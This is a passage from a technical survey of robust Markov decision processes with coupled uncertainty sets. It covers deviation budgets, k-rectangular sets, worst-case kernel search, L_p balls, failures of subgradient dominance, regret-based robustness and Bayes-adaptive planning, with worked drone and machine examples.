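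Mannor and colleagues describe two ways an agent can recognise a deviation. There may be an external sign, such as a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash during portfolio management, or the outcome itself may be extremely unlikely under the nominal parameters. Grand-Clément calls the assumption a significant departure from the usual robust MDP, in which the agent sees only states and actions. A single transition proves that a deviation occurred only if the nominal kernel gives it zero probability. The drone can reach the platform with or without a gust, so its arrival there does not prove that there was a gust.

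The adaptive version also models lasting errors poorly, since a wrong friction coefficient affects every step and would soon exceed any small budget. The fixed version better describes permanent errors confined to a few states, but it is NP-hard.

### From budgets to k-rectangular sets

In *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016), Mannor, Mebel and Xu extended the idea to other kinds of coupling. When the agent learns the true next-state distributions for some states, this may narrow the possibilities for the rest. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, what the agent learns can leave at most $k$ different sets of possibilities. For an s-rectangular set, $k=1$, because learning about one state reveals nothing about another. For a budget of $D$ deviations, $k=D+1$, because anywhere from 0 to $D$ deviations may remain. For the two bearings, $k=3$, because the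 bearing may be unknown, known to be light or known to be heavy.

The planner adds the current set of possibilities, $x$, to the state. If $x_s$ contains the rows still possible in state $s$, and $x'$ is what remains possible after the adversary has chosen $P_s$ from it, the recursion is

$$v(s,x)=\max_a\inf_{P_s\in x_s}\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\big[r(s,a,s')+v(s',x')\big].$$

The enlarged problem has at most $k$ times as many states as the original, but $k$ can be very large. If the uncertainty set is a union of several s-rectangular sets, each observation may rule out some of them, so the planner may have to track every combination of sets that could remain. With twenty sets, there can be more than a million combinations.

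The method assumes a finite number of steps and at most one visit to each state, and Grand-Clément notes that it is unclear how to extend it to an infinite horizon. It also requires the agent to observe more than a budget model does. After every step, the agent must learn the next-state distributions that the adversary chose, as well as the state the process reached. The machine's operator would have to be told the breakdown probability after one step of fast running, but in practice would see only whether the machine broke.

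The table compares the models. "Fixed" means that the adversary chooses the parameters once, before the run.

| Model | Form of coupling | Reward structure | Policy type | Computational status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-rectangular, restricted rewards | Rows mix $r$ shared, independent factors | No dependence on the next state | Stationary and deterministic | Polynomial; same values as the sa-rectangular extension |
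| r-rectangular, general rewards | As above | Any | May need memory | NP-hard to evaluate, even for $r=1$ |
| d-rectangular linear | Rows mix $d$ components, with features as weights | Linear in the features | Deterministic; depends on state and time | $d$ worst-case problems per time step |
| Deviation budget, fixed | At most $D$ states deviate | Any | May need memory | NP-hard |
| Deviation budget, fixed, known transitions | At most $D$ states have deviating rewards | Only rewards uncertain | Randomised | Polynomial; NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic |
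| Deviation budget, adaptive | At most $D$ steps deviate, and the agent observes them | Any | Deterministic; depends on state, time and remaining budget | Polynomial; time grows in proportion to $D$ |
| k-rectangular | What the agent learns leaves at most $k$ sets of possibilities | Any, over finitely many steps | Deterministic; depends on state and remaining possibilities | Up to $k$ times as many states; practical only for small $k$ |

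## Algorithms for coupled uncertainty sets

Dynamic programming over the original states generally cannot solve a coupled problem exactly, so algorithms for coupled sets search through kernels and policies directly. Most alternate between an inner search for the current policy's worst kernel and an outer step that improves the policy against that kernel.

### Why the inner search is the bottleneck

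The outer step is cheap once the worst kernel is known. If a policy $\pi$ has a single worst kernel $P^*$, its robust return changes with the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ at the rate

$$N(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $N(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under $P^*$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. A computer can find both by solving linear equations. The inner search is NP-hard in general, and the algorithm has to repeat it for every new policy.

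The adversary can follow a gradient too. Li and colleagues show that the return changes with the transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ at the rate

$$N(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

The adversary therefore does most damage by moving probability towards poor next states from places the agent visits often. But following this gradient can lead to the wrong kernel. Take the drone that flies to an oil platform and back in a steady wind $t$, and suppose that it now completes the return leg with probability $0.9-0.35t$. Its expected return is

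$$(0.5+0.4t)(0.9-0.35t),$$

which is 0.45 at $t=0$, rises to 0.511 at $t=0.66$ and falls to 0.495 at $t=1$. A downhill search that starts at $t=0.8$ ends at $t=1$ and reports a worst case of 0.495, when the true figure is 0.45.

This kind of mistake is dangerous because it makes the guarantee false. Planning for the rectangular extension is less harmful because it gives a floor that is too low rather than too high. A poor outer search is also less harmful, since it produces a worse policy than necessary but does not invalidate a correctly computed floor.

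### Adding noise to find the global worst case

Li and colleagues' first method, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise so that the search can escape from local minima. The uncertainty set must be described by a vector $\xi$ of $q$ parameters from a convex set $\Xi$, with transition probabilities that depend linearly on them. Each iteration computes

$$\xi\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}_{\Xi}\Big(\xi-\eta\,\nabla_{\xi}R(\pi,P^{\xi})+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;w\Big).$$

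Here $\eta$ is the step size, $w$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\mathrm{Proj}_\Xi$ moves the result to the nearest point in $\Xi$. After many iterations, the probability density of $\xi$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-\beta R(\pi,P^\xi)}$, so a large $\beta$ concentrates the search on the worst kernels. With $\beta=100$ in the drone example, about 98 per cent of this distribution lies on the side of the peak that contains the true worst case, and the average return is 0.46.

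The price is the number of iterations. To bring the average error below $\epsilon$, the theorem requires on the order of

$$\frac{\exp(c\,q^{b})}{\epsilon^{a}},\qquad a>4,\quad b>1,$$

with an unspecified constant $c$. Ten times the accuracy takes more than 10,000 times as many iterations, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. That may be acceptable for a simulator with two unknown settings, but a fully unknown kernel with 10 states and 10 actions has 900 free parameters. The bound also concerns the average over runs. By Li and colleagues' corollary, being 95 per cent sure of an error below 0.2 requires an average error of 0.01.

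### A cheaper search and what its error bound is worth

Their other method, conservative policy iteration, drops the noise. At the current kernel, it replaces the return by its linear approximation, finds the kernel in the set that minimises this approximation, and moves part of the way towards it. It stops when the approximation promises an improvement of no more than $\epsilon$, which takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations. The kernel $\hat P$ that it finds satisfies

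$$R(\pi,\hat P)-\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\ \le\ m\,(2\epsilon+\kappa).$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how far the set is from being rectangular. It is the largest extra reduction in return, over all kernels, that the linear approximation predicts when the adversary can combine rows from different kernels. For an s-rectangular set, $\kappa$ is zero, so the method finds the true worst case. The factor $m$ is the largest ratio between the discounted visits to a state under any two kernels in the rectangular extension. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable from every other under all those kernels.

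The bound can be very loose. In an extension of the machine example, the adversary can choose the light bearing, the heavy bearing or any average of the two. For an agent that starts in the working state and always runs the machine fast, $\kappa$ is 11.9 and $m$ is 4.5, so the bound allows an error of 53.7. Yet the method gives exactly the right answer, 39.1, because the return falls steadily from the heavy bearing to the light one.

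Measuring $\kappa$ and $m$ only at the kernel the method found tightens the bound to 11.1. Subtracting this from 39.1 gives a floor of 28.0, the same as the rectangular extension gives. The two floors match exactly only in simple cases, but the first can never be higher than the extension's, because the inequality also holds for every kernel in the extension. Robust value iteration therefore gives a certified floor that is at least as good. The search takes less computation and adds an upper limit, since the robust return cannot exceed the return under any kernel in the set. Together the two methods place the robust return between 28.0 and 39.1.

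Li and colleagues tested both searches on a two-by-two grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a randomly generated policy, running 500 iterations of each. On an sa-rectangular set, both found the global worst case. On a coupled set that approximated a joint likelihood region, the method that needs less computation stopped at a local optimum, while the Langevin method found a kernel that was worse for the policy. The difference shrank as the region grew, because a region that contains almost every possible kernel is almost rectangular. The results match the theory, but they come from a problem with four states and 48 free parameters, so they give little evidence of how the Langevin method would perform on a larger one.

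### Balls around the nominal kernel

Some coupled sets have enough structure that an algorithm can avoid a blind search. Kumar and colleagues study an $L_p$ ball of kernels whose total error $\lVert P-\hat P\rVert_p$ is at most $\rho$. In their analysis, the adversary first divides the total error among the state-action pairs, giving each a budget $b_{sa}$ with $\lVert b\rVert_p\le\rho$, and then chooses a kernel within those budgets. For fixed budgets, the allowed kernels form an sa-rectangular ball, so the coupled ball is a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular balls.

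For each of those, the worst kernel has the simple form mentioned earlier, which Kumar and colleagues, in their work on rectangular sets, call a rank-one perturbation of the nominal kernel:

$$P=\hat P-b\,k^{\top}.$$

Every row changes in the same direction $k$, and only the size of the change differs. The entries of $k$ add up to zero and its norm is at most 1. Because the perturbation is so simple, a standard formula for inverting matrices gives the robust return in terms of the nominal model alone:

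$$\min_{P}R(\pi,P)=R(\pi,\hat P)-\max_{b,k}\ \frac{\gamma\,\langle k,v\rangle\,B}{1+\gamma\,\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

Here $v$ is the nominal value function, $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, $v_b(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of the budgets at the states the agent visits from state $s$, and $B$ is the average of $v_b$ over the starting states. The numerator is larger when the adversary places its budget where the agent goes often and pushes the agent towards poor states. The denominator accounts for the push doing less harm if it also keeps the agent away from states with large budgets.

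Suppose the agent always runs the machine fast, and the nominal probabilities are 0.1 for a breakdown and 0.25 for a repair. The adversary can raise the breakdown probability by $x$ and lower the repair probability by $y$, subject to $x^2+y^2\le0.01$, which corresponds to an $L_2$ ball of radius 0.141. From the working state, the loss is

$$\frac{83.3x+16.7y}{1+1.67(x-y)}.$$

It is largest at about $x=0.092$ and $y=0.039$, where it equals 7.6, so the robust return is 42.4. The rectangular extension allows $x=y=0.1$, which lowers the robust return to 40, no better than running slowly.

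The evaluation algorithm finds the largest loss by bisection. For a trial loss $\lambda$, it checks whether any choice of $b$ and $k$ makes the numerator larger than $\lambda$ times the denominator. With $\lambda=5$, this holds if $75x+25y$ can exceed 5. Its maximum is 7.9, so the largest loss is greater than 5. With $\lambda=10$, the corresponding maximum is 7.5, so the largest loss is less than 10.

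In larger problems, each trial requires a difficult maximisation over all possible budgets. For $L_2$ balls, Kumar and colleagues do this approximately using eigenvectors, which takes on the order of $S^3A^3$ operations for $S$ states and $A$ actions. They compared this method with three others on problems with eight actions and various numbers of states, giving each the same computing time. The eigenvector method found much larger losses than sampling random kernels or random rank-one perturbations. A general-purpose local optimiser did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution. Its better average suggests that the eigenvector step sometimes misses the true maximum, in which case the reported floor is too high.

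### Which balls have polynomial-time evaluation

An early version of *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) argued that the known NP-hardness proof does not apply to $L_p$ balls. The proof needs many separate linear constraints, and a ball has only one constraint on its size. But showing that one hardness proof does not apply does not provide a fast algorithm. The final version claims a polynomial-time evaluation algorithm only for $L_1$ balls, a case that Wang and Si also single out.

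The $L_1$ case is easy because, for a fixed direction $k$, the loss is a ratio of two linear functions of the budgets, and such a ratio is largest at a corner of the allowed region. In an $L_1$ ball, a corner puts the whole budget on one state-action pair. By the same reasoning, the direction that maximizes the loss moves probability from one next state to one other. An algorithm can therefore try every combination of a state-action pair and two next states, of which there are fewer than $S^3A$. In the machine example with $x+y\le0.1$, the adversary puts the whole budget on breakdowns, and the robust return is 42.9.

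The worst case in an $L_1$ ball is a model with one badly wrong row and no other errors, whereas estimation from limited data usually leaves small errors in every row.

### The small-radius assumption

Like the penalty formula for rectangular balls, the formula for the loss assumes that every perturbation in the ball gives valid probabilities. This is a strong restriction because, if the nominal kernel gives any transition a probability of zero, every ball with a positive radius includes kernels in which that probability is negative. For example, slow running never breaks the machine, so a ball around the machine's whole kernel violates the assumption, although this does not matter while the agent only runs the machine fast. In most robot and grid-world problems, the agent can reach only a few next states from any state, so nearly all transition probabilities are zero.

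Even when no transition probability is zero, the permitted radius shrinks as the number of possible next states grows. With 500 possible next states, at least one has a probability of 0.002 or less. An $L_1$ ball of radius $\rho$ can lower any single probability by $\rho/2$, so $\rho$ can be at most 0.004. The adversary can then move only 0.2 per cent of the probability in a single row of the entire kernel.

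With a larger radius, the formula can give a floor that is too low, as the penalty formula can, or it can fail completely. In the machine example, its denominator reaches zero when the breakdown probability is 0.1 and the repair probability is $-0.35$, which is invalid. Forbidding changes to impossible transitions would keep the probabilities valid, but the rows would then allow different directions of change, and the formula requires the same direction for every row.

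### Policies that no small change can improve

In 2023, Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed that if the inner search always succeeds, gradient steps on the policy reach the global optimum for any compact uncertainty set. Their method, projected subgradient descent, takes a step to improve the policy under the current worst kernel, then moves to the nearest valid policy. If several kernels tie for worst, it uses any weighted average of their gradients, called a subgradient. They claimed that on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ steps are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy.

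The claim depends on a property called subgradient dominance. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's worst-case cost, which the agent wants to minimise, and let $G(\pi)$ be the largest improvement that a linear approximation at $\pi$ promises. The property holds if, for some constant $D$ and every policy,

$$J(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi')\le D\,G(\pi).$$

A policy that no small change can improve is then globally optimal. Ordinary MDPs have this property if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

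Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that it can fail with only two candidate kernels. Their example has a costly state $s_+$, which charges 1 each time the agent leaves it, and two free states. All moves are certain:

| State | Action | Next state, kernel 1 | Next state, kernel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | $a_2$ | $s_+$ | $s_1$ |
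| $s_2$ | $a_1$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$ | $a_2$ | $s_2$ | $s_+$ |
| $s_+$ | Either | $s_2$ | $s_1$ |

The agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it always takes $a_1$, it incurs a cost only when it starts in $s_+$, so its expected discounted cost is 0.1 under either kernel. If it always takes $a_2$, its expected discounted cost is 0.505 under either kernel, because it also incurs a cost once when it starts in whichever of $s_1$ and $s_2$ leads to $s_+$.

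An agent that always takes $a_2$ cannot improve gradually. If it switches to $a_1$ a tenth of the time in $s_1$, its cost under kernel 1 falls slightly, to 0.501. Under kernel 2 it used to be safe in $s_1$, but $a_1$ now sometimes takes it to $s_2$, where $a_2$ leads to $s_+$, so its cost rises to 1.13. A change in $s_2$ has the same effect with the kernels swapped. Each change that helps under one kernel does more harm under the other, so every small change makes the worst case worse. Always taking $a_2$ is therefore a strict local minimum, and the paper proves that subgradient descent started there with small steps stays close to it.

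Kitamura and colleagues also locate the errors in two earlier proofs. Wang, Ho and Petrik's argument bounds a non-negative quantity above by a non-positive one, which is possible only if the policy is already optimal. The other proof, in a 2025 paper by Kitamura and different coauthors, treats the gradients of tied kernels as interchangeable with their averages. But two opposite nonzero gradients can average to zero, which stops the search even though each kernel's gradient still gives a direction of improvement.

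### Finite lists of models

A finite list is the easiest coupled set to evaluate, since the planner can check each kernel in turn, as with the two bearings, and then update the policy using the gradient under the worst one. Finding the best stationary policy is still hard, as shown by another reduction from satisfiability, this time from 3-SAT, an NP-hard version with three variables in each clause. Each variable becomes a state, where the agent's action sets it to true or false, and each clause becomes a kernel that leads the agent through its three variables in turn. The agent escapes if one of its choices makes the clause true, and otherwise receives a penalty. Because a stationary policy makes the same choice in a state under every kernel, some policy avoids all penalties only if a single assignment makes every clause true.

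Kitamura and colleagues start from the same problem to prove that even approximate solutions are hard to find. For a finite list of kernels, it is NP-hard to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one for any

$$\epsilon<\frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ this limit is 3.6, and the maximum possible cost is 10. Earlier hardness results left open whether the difficulty came only from finding the worst kernel. Here finding the worst kernel is easy, and the problem is hard because of the choice of policy.

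Gradient methods can still be useful for short lists. A planner can run the search from several starting policies and keep the resulting policy with the best worst case. In the example above, a run that starts near "always $a_1$" can find the optimum. No practical number of restarts guarantees finding the best policy in general, but the planner can compute the final policy's worst-case return exactly, and that value is valid even if the search missed the best policy.

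### Conditions that restore convergence

Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient dominance holds if every state has a positive starting probability and at least one of two conditions is met. Either each policy has a unique worst kernel, or one of each policy's worst kernels gives the highest cost among them for every state and action at once. Both conditions prevent the worst kernels from requiring conflicting changes to the policy.

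| Uncertainty | Does subgradient descent reach a near-optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| Finite list of kernels | Not in general; the problem is NP-hard |
| Finite sa-rectangular set of kernels with a list of cost functions | Not in general; the problem is NP-hard |
| Only the costs are uncertain, even if coupled | Yes |
| sa-rectangular or r-rectangular kernels | Yes |
| s-rectangular kernels | Open; the paper conjectures that dominance holds |

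Where the answer is yes, the proven bound on the number of steps is still enormous, because it contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. The result shows that the algorithm does not get stuck, but it does not predict running times.

A planner can also make the worst kernel unique by penalizing the adversary for moving away from the nominal kernel. If the uncertainty set is convex, a large enough penalty on the squared distance achieves this even when states are coupled. But the penalty discourages the adversary from choosing the most harmful kernels. The resulting value can therefore be better than the true worst case, so it is not a lower bound on performance over the original set.

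### Which earlier claims are affected

The counterexample refutes Wang, Ho and Petrik's convergence claim for general compact sets. Li and colleagues had already objected that the proof assumes each policy has finitely many worst-case kernels, which is difficult to check. The counterexample shows that the claim can fail even when this assumption holds. The method no longer has a convergence proof for s-rectangular sets, but planners can still use robust value iteration for them.

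Kitamura's 2025 paper with a different group studies robust constrained MDPs, in which a policy must also keep several other worst-case costs below set limits. Its claim of an efficient algorithm also fails, because even deciding whether any policy meets those limits is NP-hard with an sa-rectangular set of kernels.

Kumar and colleagues combined their evaluation algorithm with Wang, Ho and Petrik's result to claim convergence to the best policy in $O(1/\epsilon^8)$ iterations. That claim no longer has a valid proof, but their formula for evaluating a fixed policy does not depend on it.

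The position of Li and colleagues is less clear. They add an outer search to their evaluation methods and claim that it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ iterations, each including a computationally demanding evaluation. Kitamura and colleagues cite this work among those that took subgradient dominance to hold, but Li and colleagues' evaluation methods assume a convex set, and a list of two kernels is not convex. If the adversary in the example may also average the two kernels, the even mixture becomes the worst case for always taking $a_2$, with a cost of 3.17, and shifting towards $a_1$ lowers that cost. The trap disappears, so this example does not show that convex coupled sets can have one.

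### Average reward and continuous time

Discounting makes little sense for a system that runs indefinitely and whose distant future matters as much as its present. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025), the aim is instead to maximise the long-run average reward per step. The agent learns from a single recorded run, made under a policy that may be unknown. The uncertainty set contains the kernels that satisfy

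$$\sum_{s,a}f(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le h,$$

where $\tilde P$ contains the observed transition frequencies, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $f(s,a)$ is the share of the run spent on each state-action pair. The single limit $h$ couples the states, as in a joint likelihood region. After a run of $T$ steps, the chance that the computed floor exceeds the true average reward falls roughly as $e^{-hT}$. With $h=0.003$ and 1,000 steps, that is about 5 per cent. Li and colleagues prove that, for long runs, no other estimator with this level of reliability is less conservative.

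This is a strong statistical reason to use a coupled set, but it doesn't make the set easier to search. Their inner search uses Langevin dynamics, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions, though they report that it works well on standard test problems. Their policy search needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ iterations if the worst-case kernels are supplied separately. Wang and Si describe another 2025 method for average rewards, a projected policy gradient for general coupled sets with convergence results for both the inner and outer searches. They also report that an optimal policy for the average reward may not exist even when the set is s-rectangular.

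Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend gradient methods to systems described by differential equations. An adversary picks the equations' parameters, and the algorithm alternates between finding bad parameters and improving the policy. In control problems whose dynamics include a neural network, their continuous-time gradients outperformed robust methods designed for discrete steps. In response to the counterexample, Veeravalli and colleagues base their convergence proof on separate conditions for the policy and the adversary, and on a limit on how much the dynamics may shift between the adversary's updates. They acknowledge that the adversary's condition may require rectangularity and that coupled sets may need a correction like the one in Li and colleagues' error bound.

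## Policies that learn about the environment while acting

When the kernel is unknown but fixed, every transition the agent observes is evidence about later ones. A policy with memory can use this evidence to guarantee a higher return than any stationary policy can, as the earlier betting example showed. However, gathering the evidence may require taking harmful actions.

### One observation can reveal the model

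Grand-Clément gives an example with three states. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1, and the other leads to a bad state with reward 0. Both states lead back to the start. The uncertainty set contains two kernels. Action $a_1$ leads to the good state under one kernel, and action $a_2$ does under the other.

A stationary policy takes $a_1$ with some probability $x$ at every visit, so the adversary can hold its chance of reaching the good state down to the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The best choice is $x=\tfrac12$, which guarantees

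$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},$$

or 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A learning policy tosses the coin only once. If the first action leads to the good state, the agent repeats it forever, and otherwise it switches to the other action for good. This guarantees

$$\gamma\Big(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big),$$

or 4.29. An agent that knew the kernel from the start would get 4.74, so not knowing it costs only 0.45, the expected loss on the first choice.

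The set is s-rectangular, since only the starting state has uncertain transitions, but it is not convex. Adding every mixture of the two kernels to the set removes the advantage of memory, as with the two fast settings described earlier. Action $a_1$ then leads to the good state with probability $p$ and $a_2$ with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can take any value between 0 and 1. At $p=\tfrac12$, every policy returns 2.37.

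Learning can still increase the return when the environment is not the worst one. After its first observation, the learning policy reaches the good state with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$ on each later visit, which is never below one half. At $p=0.9$ its return is 3.60, while a policy that tosses a coin at every visit has a return of 2.37 for every $p$. A planner who compares only worst cases would rate the two policies equal.

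### Low regret makes a policy robust-optimal

One wrong choice at the start does not lower the long-run average reward per step. In the two-kernel example, the learning policy guarantees an average of 0.5, while the best stationary policy guarantees 0.25. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, give a test for whether some stationary policy is optimal against a fixed kernel when the set of kernels is compact and s-rectangular. They assume that the agent can steer the process between any two states under every kernel, and that the adversary can do the same against every stationary policy. Under these assumptions, an optimal stationary policy exists if and only if the average-reward Bellman equation has the same solution whichever side moves first. In the example the solutions are 0.25 and 0.5, so no stationary policy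 is optimal.

In their 2026 paper on coupled sets, Wang and Si prove a more general result, which concerns regret. Let $g_P$ be the highest long-run average reward that an agent could earn if it knew the kernel $P$. The expected regret of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_P(T)=T\,g_P-\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Regret is sublinear if $\mathrm{Reg}_P(T)/T$ tends to zero, which means that the agent eventually earns as much per step as if it had known the kernel. The theorem says that if one policy has sublinear regret under every kernel in the set, that policy is robust-optimal, and its guaranteed average is

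$$g^*=\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}g_P.$$

No policy can average more than $g_P$ under $P$, so no policy can guarantee more than $g^*$. A policy with sublinear regret averages exactly $g_P$ under each kernel, so its worst average is $g^*$. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the set. The agent doesn't have to find the worst kernel either, although computing $g^*$ still requires minimising over the set.

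Such a policy also avoids conservatism in the long run. Suppose the machine from earlier sections breaks with probability 0.1 or 0.5 when run fast, and each repair attempt succeeds with probability 0.25. The best long-run average reward is 8.57 in the first case, from running fast, and 8 in the second, from running slowly. Always running slowly averages 8 in both cases, whereas a policy with sublinear regret averages 8.57 in the first and 8 in the second.

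A policy with sublinear regret exists if every kernel in the set is weakly communicating. A kernel is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state in some core group to any other state in it, and the process eventually leaves all other states for good under every stationary policy. Wang and Si start from Zhang and Xie's 2023 algorithm, whose regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$ with high probability. They set its probability of failure to $1/\sqrt T$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret after a failure is at most $T$, so the possibility of failure adds at most $\sqrt T$ to the expected regret. Because $T$ must be set in advance, the agent restarts the algorithm for successive periods, each twice as long as the last.

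Weak communication matters because it lets the agent recover from mistakes. Wang and Si give a variant of the two-kernel example that lacks it, because the good and bad states are permanent. An agent that knew the kernel would earn an average reward of 1. An agent that doesn't know the kernel gets only one choice, and under at least one of the kernels it chooses the wrong action with probability at least 1/2. Its regret under that kernel is at least about $T/2$, however much it remembers. Learning theorists call an action with irreversible bad consequences a trap. A drone that can destroy itself in a crash faces a trap, so the theorem does not apply to it.

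### What a long-run average can hide

Even when every mistake is reversible, the average reward ignores any loss that becomes negligible when spread over an infinite future. An agent that takes a worthless action for its first million steps and the best action ever after has an optimal average. To measure such losses, Wang and Si define the transient value

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-g^*\big)\Big],$$

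which adds up how far the rewards exceed or fall short of the guaranteed average. If the best action pays 1 and the worthless one pays 0, the wasteful agent has a transient value of minus one million. Wang and Si also construct an optimal policy with a transient value of minus infinity, which keeps taking the worthless action, but ever more rarely.

Ordinary learning algorithms have a similar problem because they never stop exploring. If their regret is of order $\sqrt T$, the cumulative shortfall under a worst-case kernel can grow at the same rate. Under any other kernel, the agent can earn more than $g^*$ per step in the long run, and this surplus eventually exceeds the reward lost to exploring.

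However, "eventually" can be a long time, and the transient value does not measure how long. Suppose that $g_P$ is 0.001 above $g^*$ and that the regret is $10\sqrt T$. The cumulative shortfall then grows for 25 million steps, reaching 25,000, before it starts to shrink. This kernel still does not lower the transient value, because the definition takes a limit for each kernel separately. A good transient value is therefore weaker evidence of safe early behaviour than its name suggests.

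### Acting on the worst model until the data reject it

Wang and Si's policy reduces the reward lost to exploration under the worst kernel. The agent starts with a stationary policy that is optimal for that kernel and continuously tests whether the observed transitions fit the kernel. If the test rejects the kernel, the agent switches to a learning algorithm.

Suppose the machine has two fast settings, A and B, and that one of two models is correct:

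| Model | Breakdown probability of A | Breakdown probability of B | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst model | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 (run A) |
| Alternative | 0.5 | 0.02 | 11.1 (run B) |

The agent starts by running A. The test tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed transitions under the alternative divided by their probability under the worst model. Each breakdown multiplies the ratio by 10, and each fast step without one multiplies it by 0.53. The test rejects the worst model when the ratio reaches $1/\rho$. With $\rho=0.001$, breakdowns on the first three fast steps are enough to reject it.

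If the worst model is correct, the expected ratio never exceeds 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever rejecting the model is at most $\rho$. If the model is wrong in a way that the agent's actions reveal, the expected time to rejection grows only in proportion to $\ln(1/\rho)$. The planner can therefore make false alarms very rare without delaying correct rejections by much. When there are many alternatives, the test averages the ratio over all possible transition matrices.

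The agent works in epochs and restarts the test in each one. Epoch $j$ lasts $2^j$ steps and uses $\rho=2^{-\zeta j}$, where $\zeta$ is a constant above 1. A false alarm can spoil at most the rest of its epoch, so its expected cost is at most $2^{-(\zeta-1)j}$, and these costs add up to a finite total. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}\ \ge\ -\frac{2^{\zeta}}{2^{\zeta}-1}\,D-\frac{1}{2^{\zeta-1}-1},$$

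where $D$ is the largest difference in long-run prospects between two states under the worst model. For the machine, $D$ is 40 in its own units of reward. With $\zeta=3$, the expected shortfall under the worst model never exceeds about 50, or roughly four steps of full output.

If the alternative is correct, each epoch still starts with setting A, so the machine breaks several times before the test rejects the worst model. But the first million steps contain only 19 epochs, and the average loss per step from these breakdowns approaches zero in the long run.

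The theorem assumes that only one kernel attains the worst average. It also assumes that the initial policy keeps visiting every state, or at least the states needed to detect a wrong model. Even then, the agent may miss a better policy. If the machine has one fast setting, whose breakdown probability is either 0.1 or 0.5, the agent starts by running it slowly. Slow running never breaks the machine, so the test gets no evidence about the breakdown probability and the agent never switches. It earns the guaranteed 8 per step but never learns whether running fast would earn 8.57.

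### Bayes-adaptive planning and recurrent policies

A planner who is willing to assign a probability to each kernel can maximise the average return instead of the worst case. Bayes-adaptive planning adds these probabilities, the belief $b$, to the state and solves

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P_b(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s',b')\big],$$

where $P_b$ is the average kernel under the belief and $b'$ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken account of the move to $s'$. Because $b'$ appears in the equation, the planner values an action partly for what it would reveal.

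The table compares three policies for the machine with one fast setting. The machine starts in working order, and the discount factor is 0.8. The average is calculated with both breakdown probabilities equally likely.

| Policy | Return at breakdown probability 0.1 | Return at breakdown probability 0.5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run fast | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Always run slowly | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
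| Run fast until the first breakdown, then slowly | 48.6 | 33.3 | 41.0 | 33.3 |

The policy that experiments has the highest average, so a Bayes-adaptive planner would run the machine fast at first. A robust planner would run it slowly from the start.

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is rarely practical because the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of steps. A recurrent policy, which is a neural network with an internal memory that summarises past observations, is an approximation that takes less computation. Engineers can train it with domain randomisation, without revealing each run's physical parameters to the network. Maximising the average return over these runs is the Bayes-adaptive objective, with the distribution of simulators as the prior belief. If training draws each kernel in Grand-Clément's example half the time, a policy without memory averages 2.37, while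 a recurrent policy can reach 4.29.

Training may not find that policy, and the network's belief is hard to read from its memory. An explicit Bayes-adaptive planner can output the probability it assigns to each kernel. An engineer can also change the planner's prior and plan again, whereas changing the prior of a recurrent policy generally means retraining it.

Both methods depend on the prior. If the planner in Grand-Clément's example gives a probability of 0.9 to the kernel under which $a_1$ is the right action, it starts with $a_1$. If the other kernel is correct, its return is then 3.84, less than the 4.29 that the coin toss guarantees. If the good and bad states are permanent, its return after the same mistake is 0. A prior that gives the true kernel a probability of zero is even worse, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

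### Environments outside the agent's hypotheses

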